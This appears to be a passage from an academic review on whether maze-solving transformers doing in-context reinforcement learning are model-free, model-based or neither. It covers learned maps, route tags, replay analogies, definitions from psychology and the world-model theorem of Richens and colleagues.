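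The maze transformers can easily mix neighbouring states, because each memory token contains both a state and the state that followed it. The growing resemblance to the true layout could therefore be a by-product of combining neighbouring transitions. But mixing alone cannot explain why different mazes come to share a code. If a second corridor has three codes at right angles to the first corridor's three, mixing produces the same distances within each corridor, but the two sets of vectors remain at right angles to each other. To give matching rooms similar vectors, the network has to translate unfamiliar codes into a common code for positions. Later layers can then apply the same weights in every maze.

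Language models make a similar separation between names and places in a structure. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They found that the vector for a name $n$ in a role $s$ is roughly a sum of two parts,

$$a(n,s)\approx\phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(s).$$

To test this, they took the difference between the vectors for one name in two roles, then added it to the vector for one person in a new prompt and subtracted it from the vector for another. In most of the settings they tried, the models answered as if those two people had exchanged roles. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) reports that networks trained only to predict transitions in varied mazes, without any training on actions, also implicitly learn a map, though the evidence is a visualisation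 of 12 trajectories in four new mazes.

A network's activity may contain a map that has no effect on its output. Arditi removed 32 of Llama-3.1-8B's induction heads, which are attention operations that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. The model's accuracy at predicting valid next words fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained visible in its activity. Lepori and colleagues gave models a random walk over a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule such as "two steps down". The models reached about 40 per cent accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid, but some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates.

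Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found more evidence that a model uses its map of the layout. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's activity at the last word of a prompt with its activity from a prompt based on a different layout. In late layers, this switched the predictions almost completely to the other layout. The model even favoured connections from that layout that had never appeared in the prompt it was reading. But late activity may already contain the next-word prediction, so replacing it could transfer the prediction without the map. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that local copying and a representation of the whole layout both contribute.

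### The grids: heading straight for the goal

For the maze transformers, the case that the map matters rests on how the network appears to choose its moves. Fang and Rajan propose three steps for the grids:

1. The network joins neighbouring transitions to place the states on a flat map.
2. In layer 2, the query token computes the angle from the query state to the goal.
3. The network moves in the direction closest to that angle.

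Joining transitions works because each action always has the same effect on position. If $d(a)$ is the change in coordinates that action $a$ produces, the offset from the query state to the goal is the sum of the changes along any recorded path between them:

$$(\Delta x,\Delta y)=\sum_t d(a_t),\qquad \theta=\mathrm{atan2}(\Delta y,\Delta x).$$

Suppose the columns and rows of a 5 × 5 grid run from 0 to 4 and the agent is at (1, 1). In its record, it once went from there up twice, right three times and down once, and then found the goal. These moves add up to (0, 2) + (3, 0) + (0, −1) = (3, 1), so the goal is at (4, 2). Its angle is about 18°, where 0° means right and 90° means up, and the agent goes right. It can make this choice even if it has never gone right from that square. If the rest of the record has located the squares in between, the agent can continue as follows:

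| Position | Offset to the goal | Angle | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 18° | Right |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 27° | Right |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 45° | Up (right is equally good) |
| (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 0° | Right |

The agent reaches the goal in four moves instead of the six in its record. The algorithm therefore explains the network's shortcuts, though it doesn't store values or look up the states along a route. It also fits the earlier finding that straight-line closeness to the goal was easier to decode than discounted value.

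Three kinds of evidence support the proposed steps. Fang and Rajan decoded positions on the map and the angle to the goal from the network's activity. Attention between tokens depended on the distance between their states, as expected if the network builds its map from neighbouring transitions. The results of ablations in particular layers were also consistent with the proposed order of the steps.

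The decoding results leave some doubt about whether the network computes an angle. Even if the query token contained only the two positions, a linear probe could estimate $\cos\theta$, the horizontal part of the direction, quite well, because the horizontal offset alone accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in $\cos\theta$ over all pairs of different squares in a 5 × 5 grid. Ablations show that the network needs the information that passes through a particular layer, but not what form this information takes. A network that kept the offset, such as (3, 1), and moved along its larger component would make the same choices as one that computed the angle. Both would use a map to head for the goal, so the doubt concerns only the last part of the algorithm. Rotating the decoded direction inside the network and checking whether the agent turns would be a more direct test.

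An agent that always heads straight for the goal should get stuck behind walls. Suppose the agent is at (1, 2), the goal is at (3, 2), and a wall separates columns 1 and 2 in rows 1 to 3. The goal is directly to the right, so the agent walks into the wall. If it happens to step down to (1, 1), the offset to the goal becomes (2, 1), and it tries to go right again. The shortest route takes six moves and starts with two moves down, the first of which increases the straight-line distance to the goal.

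Fang and Rajan's grids had no inner walls, and the transitions were the same in every task. Adding a wall and testing the already trained network would show whether it can take account of a blocked move in its record or simply heads for the goal. Training a new network on grids with varied walls would show whether it learns another algorithm when going straight to the goal no longer works. If the trained network failed in the first experiment, that would support Fang and Rajan's account of it but would not predict the result of the second experiment.

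### The trees: marking the route

A flat map is little help in a tree, where a state that is near the goal on paper may be on another branch. Fang and Rajan propose a different algorithm for these mazes:

1. Starting from the rewarded transition, the network joins transitions backward from the goal towards the root, the state at the top of the tree.
2. Memory tokens on the route between the root and the goal acquire a tag, a pattern of activity that marks them as part of that route.
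3. If the query state has no tag, the agent moves up to the parent, the state directly above.
4. If the query state has a tag, the agent reads the action, left or right, from the tagged memory token.

Working backward from the goal is easier because each state has only one parent, whereas working forward from the root would require the network to consider up to two children at every level. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* gives the same reason why its one-layer transformers find the path from the goal to the root before they reverse it. In those transformers, one attention head finds the next node and another controls the switch from climbing to descending. The maze transformer needs only the next move, so it does not have to write out a reversed path.

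If the goal is at the end of a branch, only the six states directly above it need the last step. The root's lack of a parent causes no problem, because the root is always one of these six states and should always have a tag.

Always going up would be correct in 95 per cent of non-goal states, but it would never reach a goal at the end of a branch. An agent that starts at the end of a branch in the other half of the tree needs six moves up and then six down. Average accuracy over all states is therefore weak evidence about the tags, and the six states where the correct move is down need to be tested separately.

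Fang and Rajan could decode from the memory tokens whether a transition was on the route to the goal. They could also decode inverse actions, meaning the actions that would undo earlier ones. For example, if the agent has moved up from a left child, the inverse action is left. They also ran sufficiency tests, which keep the tokens that the proposed algorithm uses, block others, and check whether the network still chooses correctly. The results supported the proposed algorithm.

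These tests help to establish which memories the query token needs to read, but not how the tags arose. That question matters because the number of layers limits how far the tags could spread. In the three-layer network, the query token's last round of attention reads memory tokens that have had only two rounds of attention themselves. Suppose the token for the rewarded transition already marks the state just above the goal. The tags would then reach three of the six states if each round extended the route by one step, or four if each round doubled the length of the joined stretches.

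The network must therefore do something more for states near the root, at least when the goal is at the end of a branch. The query token might join the remaining steps itself. Alternatively, the network might compare positions using its shared code for them. If this code describes each state by the turns that lead to it from the root, "left" is above "left, right" because the longer list starts with the shorter one. The network could then mark the route without joining the recorded transitions one after another. Both methods would produce the same decodable tags, so the backward joining remains a hypothesis.

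### Why the walk back matters

Causal attention also limits which tokens can carry a tag, because a token from before the first reward cannot depend on where the reward is. Fang and Rajan discuss this limit only for the grids, but it also applies to the trees. The limit implies that tokens from the agent's walk back out of the goal should be especially useful.

Suppose a three-level tree has root R, with X on the left and Y on the right. X leads to X1 on the left and X2 on the right, and Y leads to Y1 and Y2 in the same way. The goal is X2. The agent finds it, walks back to the root and then explores the other side:

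| Memory token | Transition | What the token can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R to X, by going left | No tag, because the reward has not appeared yet |
| 2 | X to X2, by going right, with a reward | X is on the route, and the action is right |
| 3 | X2 to X, by going up | X is on the route, and the inverse action is right |
| 4 | X to R, by going up | R is on the route, and the inverse action is left |
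| 5 | R to Y, by going right | Y is not on the route |
| 6 | Y to Y1, by going left | Y1 is not on the route |

If the agent is now at Y1, it finds no tag for that state and moves up to Y. Y has no tag either, so the agent moves up again to R. There it reads token 4 and goes left. At X, it reads token 2 or token 3 and goes right to the goal.

Token 4 is important because it is the first token after the reward that connects the root to the correct branch. It records the action up, which is useless at the root, so the network has to convert it into its inverse. The transition does not show whether X is the left or the right child, but the network can get this information at token 4 from token 1, which recorded that going left from R leads to X.

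If the record ended at token 2, no token for the root could have a tag. The query token would have to join tokens 1 and 2 itself, or token 2 would have to store both steps. A simple experiment in the larger trees would be to cut the record immediately after the first reward and compare the agent's decisions at different heights. If the network relies on tags from the walk back, its performance should drop most at the states far above the goal.

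Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding transformer has a stricter form of the same limit. Its input lists every connection before giving the goal, so the stretches of route it stores in spare tokens within the list cannot depend on the goal. A linear probe recovered these stretches with an F1 score of about 0.93. In the mazes, the reward appears partway through the record, so later tokens can store results for that goal.

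### Memory as a store of results

If tagged tokens already hold the right turns, the model does not have to recompute the route at the query token for every move. Computer scientists call this memoization, which means saving the result of a computation and looking it up when it is needed again. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021) review evidence in *Memory as a Computational Resource* that people also reuse past computations, and argue that memory makes computationally demanding tasks such as planning and mental arithmetic more efficient. Fang and Rajan extend this idea to their transformers, whose memory tokens contain both the original experience and results computed from it.

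They also compare the backward joining of transitions with replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. As a rat moves through a maze, different hippocampal neurons fire in different places. When the rat later pauses, the same neurons can fire again in rapid succession, sometimes in reverse order from the reward back towards the start. This replay could carry information about the reward to earlier parts of the route, much as the tree algorithm carries tags towards the root.

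The resemblance to replay is limited to the direction in which information travels. After an animal finds the reward, replay could change its memories of the outward journey. In a causal transformer, a token's activity does not change when later tokens arrive, so tokens from the outward journey cannot acquire a tag for a reward that came after them. The network has to put the result in a later token. Evidence for tags in these networks is therefore not evidence that replay produces similar tags in animals.

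No independent group appears to have replicated Fang and Rajan's analysis, but Qin and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question: whether language models combine relationships as they read them or only when a question requires it. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the first relationship. In one, Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the other, Beth is Alice's mother and Carol is again Beth's daughter, so Carol is Alice's sister.

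The researchers then ran the first prompt but replaced the activity for its second statement with activity from the other prompt. If the model had already computed how Carol was related to Alice, this swap should have changed its answer to sister, but the models generally still answered granddaughter. They had mostly stored the links separately and combined them when the question came. Some answers, especially in the family trees, did shift towards the relationship in the other prompt.

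The two results need not conflict. A question to a language model could be about any of several relationships, so working out all of them in advance would waste computation. A maze transformer always has to output the next move towards a goal, and once the reward has appeared, it can use the tokens that follow to compute part of what that move requires.

The same kind of replacement could test the tags in the maze transformers more directly. In the three-level tree, an experimenter could replace token 4's activity with its activity after an identical walk without a reward at X2, leaving the other tokens unchanged. If the query token relies on the stored tag, the agent should become less likely to go left at the root. If the query token instead joins the recorded steps when the agent has to choose, the agent should still go left, because the other tokens still show where the reward was and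 how to get there.

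## Whether "neither" follows

Fang and Rajan classify the maze transformers by elimination. They reason that a standard model-free learner would have values that could guide the agent from anywhere in the maze, and they found none. They also hold that all planning strategies "depend on retrieving intermediate states along the path from query to goal" when the agent chooses, but the network could choose correctly without retrieving them. They conclude that its strategy "lies outside the standard taxonomy of model-free and model-based reinforcement learning".

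This works only if every model-free learner has such values and every model-based learner retrieves the route when it acts. Both assumptions fail for some hand-written algorithms. REINFORCE is model-free but stores only action tendencies, so the two tests would label it "neither". Dyna plans with a model but only looks up a stored value when it acts, so the tests would label it model-free. If Dyna stored the best action instead of its value, the tests would label it "neither", even though planning had produced all its choices.

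In their abstract, Fang and Rajan claim only that the strategies are not interpretable as "standard" model-free or model-based planning. This is weaker than claiming that the network is neither model-free nor model-based. Whether the stronger claim follows depends on how one defines those terms.

### A narrow and a broad reading

Published definitions of "model-free" and "model-based" differ. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) say that model-based algorithms keep a representation of the problem that goes beyond its states and actions, usually the transitions and rewards, while model-free algorithms store value estimates. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* instead describes model-free methods as learning an action policy directly from data. In *How Sequential Interactive Processing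 Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual*, O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) define a model-based system by its ability to simulate the world over several steps and choose by the predicted states. These definitions all classify Q-learning as model-free and a planner that searches a map as model-based, but they differ on the methods in between.

On a narrow reading, a policy is model-free if it chooses actions by stored values and model-based if it plans when it acts. On a broad reading, a policy is model-based if it uses a transition model in any way, and model-free otherwise.

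| Method | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Model-free | Model-free |
| Policy gradient without values | Neither | Model-free |
| Dyna | Model-free | Model-based |
| Decision-time value iteration | Model-based | Model-based |
| Successor representation | Neither | Depends on whether a table of expected visits is a transition model |
| Latent-state strategy | Neither | Model-free, unless the belief about the situation counts as a transition model |

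On the narrow reading, some methods are neither model-free nor model-based, so "neither" can be true. But some of these methods are already well known, so a network that is neither need not have learned a new kind of algorithm.

On the broad reading, a learner either uses a transition model or does not, so "neither" is impossible by definition. The dispute is then over what counts as a model. O'Reilly and colleagues warn that if any approximate knowledge of the world is enough, the distinction may lose much of its value. Their example is the successor representation, which works much like a standard model-free system but uses information about outcomes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. If an implicit model of this kind were enough, hardly any competent agent would be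 model-free.

Fang and Rajan need the narrow reading. There are three main objections to stopping there.

### Planning in advance

The algorithm proposed for the trees looks like background planning. It joins transitions backward from the reward, marks the memories on the route, and reads the mark when the agent has to move. Working backward does not rule out calling it model-based, since Dolan and Dayan describe model-based control as a search that can run forward from the present state or backward from the end points.

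Two of Fang and Rajan's results fit this description. With each layer, decoders classified memories as on or off the route more accurately, first for memories very near the goal or very far from it and then for those in between. One would expect this order if information has to travel outward from the goal. In the last layer, the query token needed to read only memories that involved the query state, so the choice itself was close to a lookup.

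The mark is also similar to a value. Let $g(s)$ be 1 if the goal is at or below state $s$ in the tree, and 0 otherwise. For every state with two children,

$$g(s)=\max\{g(\text{left child}),\;g(\text{right child})\}.$$

The tree algorithm is value iteration for an agent that can only move down and does not discount. In the three-level tree with the goal at X2, it gives 1 for X2, X and the root, and 0 for every other state. These values do not fall with distance from the goal, so a search for discounted values would miss them over most of the route. A Q-learner that replayed the recorded downward moves could also learn them, so the algorithm is a borderline case between Dyna and experience replay, which differ only slightly.

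The best reply is that Fang and Rajan were testing for planning at the moment of choice, and that they describe the network as storing intermediate results in advance. This defends their claim on the narrow reading of "model-based", but it doesn't rule out model-based learning on the broad reading, because joining recorded transitions to find a route uses transition knowledge. A better defence would show that the network compares positions in its shared code instead of joining transitions.

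### A map as a model

In the grids, the network places the states on a flat map and heads towards the goal. Such a map is not a table of transitions, but it contains the same information. If $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is the position of state $s$ and $d(a)$ is the change that action $a$ produces, the next state is the one whose position satisfies

$$\mathrm{pos}(s')=\mathrm{pos}(s)+d(a).$$

A 5 × 5 grid has 80 possible moves from one square to another. The positions of the 25 squares and the effects of the four movements determine all of them, including moves the agent has never made.

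The network also learns this map without rewards. When Fang and Rajan set every reward in the record to zero, the resemblance between the network's activity and the layout of the grid hardly changed. In tests with rewards, the agent did equally well from squares it had seen only before the first reward and from squares it had seen only after the last one. To do well from the earlier squares, the network must combine what it learned about the layout with a later memory of the goal.

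This resembles the classic evidence for maps in animals. Dolan and Dayan recount that rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned to reach a reward there faster than rats new to the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it was evidence against the view that animals learn only responses that reward has strengthened. It would be odd to treat a map as evidence of model-based learning in rats but not in a network.

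One can reply that having a map is different from using it to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "world model" only for knowledge that predicts transitions, not for representations of the current state alone. The proposed grid algorithm never has to predict the next square. The network could also store the actions' effects in its weights and use the record only to locate each state.

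Collins and Cockburn describe an intermediate case of this kind. Some learners use a transition model to infer a hidden state after the event, but not to plan, and then update a stored value for that state by an ordinary model-free rule. The grid network may likewise use its knowledge of what actions do to locate states, and then choose by a simple rule. Such a strategy is model-based on the broad reading, which requires only some use of a transition model, but neither model-based nor model-free on the narrow one.

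### A policy without values

The remaining objection is that the policies could still be model-free. The missing values do not rule out a learner like REINFORCE, and the tree network's strong tendency to move up looks like a habit.

But this tendency comes from the outer loop, and the question is what the network learns within one maze. On that question, Fang and Rajan have better evidence than the missing values. They compared the tree network with a Q-learner that stored its values in a table, using records of 800 steps. When the agent started from a state it had visited before a reward, the two performed about equally well. When it started from a state it had visited only after the last reward, the Q-learner did worse. A basic in-context policy gradient would have the same problem, because no reward followed the agent's actions in those states.

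Fang and Rajan suggest that the network can infer inverse actions, such as going up to undo a move down. The tendency to move up could explain the result more simply. An agent that has just entered a new branch after the last reward usually has to move back up to leave it, and can do so without knowing anything about that branch. Either way, the network did not learn the action from reward in the current maze.

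The grids provide a stronger case. The network took shortcuts through squares not in its record, so it could not have been strengthening actions it had taken there. A policy-gradient learner that treats similar state codes alike might generalise to such squares, but Fang and Rajan did not test one. Their closest comparison was a deep Q-network, which can also generalise between similar codes, and it did slightly worse than the table. The shortcuts, rather than the failure to decode discounted values, therefore make a purely model-free policy learner seem unlikely in the grids.

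"Neither" is defensible on the narrow reading, but the evidence against decision-time planning is incomplete because each ablation blocked only what the query token read in a single layer. On the broad reading, the algorithms that Fang and Rajan propose would be model-based if the network really joins transitions as they suggest.

### What should happen when the maze changes

What each algorithm would do in a new situation matters more than its label. In the table below, an agent has learned a task well and then experiences one of two changes. Either the reward moves and the agent visits both the old and new places, or a passage closes and the agent runs into it once. Entries marked M come from simulations by Jensen and by Akam and colleagues, and entries marked P are predictions from the algorithm's rule.

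| Method | What it stores | When it computes | If the reward moves | If a passage closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | A value for each action in each state | After each real step | Relearns through further visits (P) | Relearns through further visits (P) |
| Policy gradient | Action tendencies | After each episode | Keeps its old habits until enough new episodes have changed them (P) | The same (P) |
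| Dyna | Transition model and action values | Between real steps | Adapts after enough replay, without further visits (P) | The same, if the model contains a detour (P) |
| Decision-time value iteration | Transition model and rewards | At each choice | Adapts at the next choice (P) | Adapts at the next choice, if the model contains a detour (P) |
| Successor representation | Expected visits and rewards | Updates the table after each step, values at each choice | Adapts at once if the old policy often reached the new place (P), otherwise keeps to its old route (M) | Relearns the table through further visits (P) |
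| Latent-state strategy | A belief, plus fixed rules in the weights | Updates the belief after each step | Adapts quickly if it has a rule for the new situation (M) | Adapts only if it has a rule for the closed passage (P) |
| Grid algorithm | A map of positions | Map in the memory tokens, direction at the query token | Keeps the map, but has two remembered goals (P) | Walks into the barrier if the goal lies behind it (P) |
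| Tree algorithm | Marks on memories along the route | As the memory tokens are processed | May follow old marks (P) | Follows the marks to the closed passage (P) |

Fang and Rajan kept the reward and the layout fixed within each maze, so all four entries for their algorithms are predictions. The experiments would be easy to run, but the change in reward or layout has to come at the end of the record. If an experimenter instead rewrites the old record with the reward in a new place, the network processes all the memories again and computes new marks. This would test learning in another maze, not whether old results persist.

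In the three-level tree, suppose the agent has found the goal at X2 and walked back to the root. A memory from that walk carries the mark for going left at the root. The reward then moves to Y1, on the right side of the tree. The agent finds X2 empty, walks back up and reaches Y1. A planner then placed at the root would go right, because its model already contains the way to Y1. The tree network has no memory of the root from after it found the new reward, and later events cannot erase the old mark in a causal transformer. It should therefore often go left, at least until its record includes a walk back from Y1. If it went right immediately, the query token would have to be joining transitions itself or comparing positions.

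The grid network could make a stranger mistake and head between the old goal and the new one. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the bottom row, the old goal is in the top left corner, and the new one is in the top right. The offsets to the goals are (−2, 4) and (2, 4). If the query token averages them, the result is (0, 4), and the agent walks straight up. Training never included two goals in one record, so it never required the network to ignore the older one.

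We learn little from closing a passage in a tree, because only one route connects any two states. A better experiment would add a few connections between branches, so that some goals have two routes, and then close one of those routes.

Psychologists have used the same two kinds of change to study people. In one experiment, 58 participants learned from three-state sequences which of two starting states led to the larger reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards at the ends or the connections between the second and third states. Either change reversed which starting state was better, but participants saw only the later parts of the new sequences before choosing again.

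A Q-learner should not change its preference in either case, because it never passes through the starting state again. A planner should change its preference equally in both cases. A learner with a successor representation should change its preference only when the rewards swap. The participants adapted in both cases, but more after the rewards swapped than after the connections did (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also took longer to respond after the connections changed. The researchers could explain these results with a mixture of planning and a successor representation, but not with any mixture of planning and Q-learning.

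Another possible explanation is a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which reports a similar experiment with 130 low-risk drinkers, also simulates such a planner. With learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, it would correct 99.9 per cent of an error about a reward after three experiences, but only 66 per cent of an error about a transition. It would therefore adapt better to new rewards without storing any expected visits. A further condition helps to separate the two accounts by changing only the rewards, so that a different action becomes best in the middle of the sequence. A planner should adapt easily to this change, while a successor representation still reflects the old action.

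### Older doubts about the split

Researchers had questioned the two categories well before anyone applied them to transformers. Collins and Cockburn argue that neither model-free nor model-based learning is a basic unit. Planning requires an agent to represent transitions and rewards, search, and choose, and some of these parts can be shared with model-free learning. A planner can look model-free because it has the wrong goal, uses an outdated map or makes a mistake in its search, so knowing that something made an agent "less model-based" is not enough to tell which part changed.

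They also point out that reinforcement learning algorithms usually start from a given set of states, whereas people and animals have to discover the states. The maze transformers face much the same problem, because they have to work out from unfamiliar codes where each state belongs. Much of what they learn in context may be this translation, and "model-free" and "model-based" describe only what a learner does afterwards.

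The learner's later processing can be very simple. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that ordinary TD learning can produce some apparently model-based choices if its input is a successor representation instead of a code for the current state. Since the learning rule is the same in both cases, the flexibility comes from the input.

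Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig raised a different problem in *Habits without values* (2019). As O'Reilly and colleagues summarise this line of criticism, model-free learners choose by values learned from reward, whereas habits are notable for being insensitive to reward. The critics therefore assign both model-free and model-based learning to the goal-directed system, and explain habits by a separate process that strengthens whatever an animal repeats. In its simplest form, such a process could be

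$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\,[1-H(s,a)]$$

for the action taken, with the strengths of the other actions shrinking. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten repetitions raise the strength from 0 to 0.65, whether or not a reward follows. This learner has neither values nor a model. It would be "neither" on the narrow reading and model-free on the broad one.

Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, thinks this disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the strength of a habit also helps to select an action, so it acts as a kind of value. His own objection is that almost every action is both model-based and model-free, since the terms describe different phases of preparing an action. He cites an experiment in which people pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle. If they already knew the rule, the circle's position activated the brain's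 control of the hand on that side, even when the other hand was correct. This did not happen if the circle appeared before they knew the rule, so the seemingly automatic response depended on earlier preparation. By the same reasoning, the tree network would be both model-based and model-free, because its memory tokens prepare the route and its query token reacts to the mark.

### Reasons to keep the distinction

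The distinction between model-free and model-based control has survived because it has produced results. Dolan and Dayan treat the two as ends of a spectrum, which allows for mixtures and intermediate methods. They also review evidence that different parts of the brain support each end. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay goal-directed even after long training, while damage to the dorsomedial striatum makes habits appear early. Such opposite effects from damage to neighbouring areas would be unexpected if the categories were only a matter of wording.

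No comparable result exists for the maze transformers. Getting one would require finding one part of a network whose removal leaves only habitual choices and another whose removal leaves only flexible ones. The tree network is a natural candidate, since it seems to combine a general tendency to move up with exceptions for states on the route.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, offer a reason why such a division might be useful. Their agent has a simple default policy $\pi_0$ and a more complex policy $\pi$ that can override it. Training maximizes

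$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)],$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $L(\pi_0)$ is the complexity of the default and $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$ measures how far the other policy departs from it. The agent therefore benefits from putting common behaviour into a simple rule and paying for exceptions only where they earn enough reward.

In one simulation, the agent had to follow a cue to one of two goals, one of which was much more common in training. The complete agent could reach both. When the researchers removed the more complex policy, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the common goal. They acknowledge that two processes are a simplification. They also built the agent with two separate networks, so the simulation gives a reason for such a division but does not show that a single transformer would develop one.

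### Do capable agents contain a model anyway?

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour reveals how its environment works if the agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals. If this applied to the maze transformers, the network would contain a transition model regardless of the probe and ablation results.

The theorem makes assumptions about both the environment and the agent. The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the current state and choose without randomness. It must also accept composite goals, which consist of several sub-goals in a given order, or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success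 must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta$ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 at a depth of 10 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,000.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The agent can start with one action, and succeed if at most $k$ of its next 100 attempts lead to $s'$, or start with another, and succeed if more than $k$ do. Its first action shows which outcome its policy favours. If its choice switches when $k$ is about 30, the probability is about 0.3.

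The mazes satisfy the theorem's conditions on the environment, but the agents do not satisfy its condition on goals. A maze transformer's only kind of goal is to reach the rewarded state. This goal has a depth of 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to succeed at the very next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. That result does not cover the maze agents either, because the rewarded state may be many steps away.

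A small example shows why being able to reach any single destination is not enough. Three rooms, A, B and C, stand in a row. Going forward leads from A to B and from B to C, and going back leads from C to B and from B to A. At either end, a move outward leaves the agent where it is. In a second layout, going forward from A leads directly to C, and everything else stays the same. The best first moves are identical:

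| Starting room | To reach A | To reach B | To reach C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Forward | Forward |
| B | Back | – | Forward |
| C | Back | Back | – |

An agent could follow this table perfectly in both layouts, so its policy does not reveal where going forward from A leads, but its policy for a composite goal would. Suppose the agent starts in A and can succeed in two ways. It can go forward and be in B at the next step, or it can first go back, staying in A, and then go forward and be in C at the next step. It must start by going forward in the original layout and by going back in the second.

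Later work relaxes some of the assumptions, but the agent must still succeed at long sequences of sub-goals, which is the assumption that matters most here. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as the tree network does, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For random choices, $\delta$ must be below one half. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals that the agent must handle.

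The requirement to succeed at every such goal may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. Unlike the maze transformers, however, these agents accepted many different composite goals.

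Even an agent that met all the conditions would not necessarily be model-based. Richens and colleagues make clear that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions. On the broad reading, a network must therefore use a transition model to count as model-based. If containing one were enough, every sufficiently general agent would be model-based, however it chose its actions.
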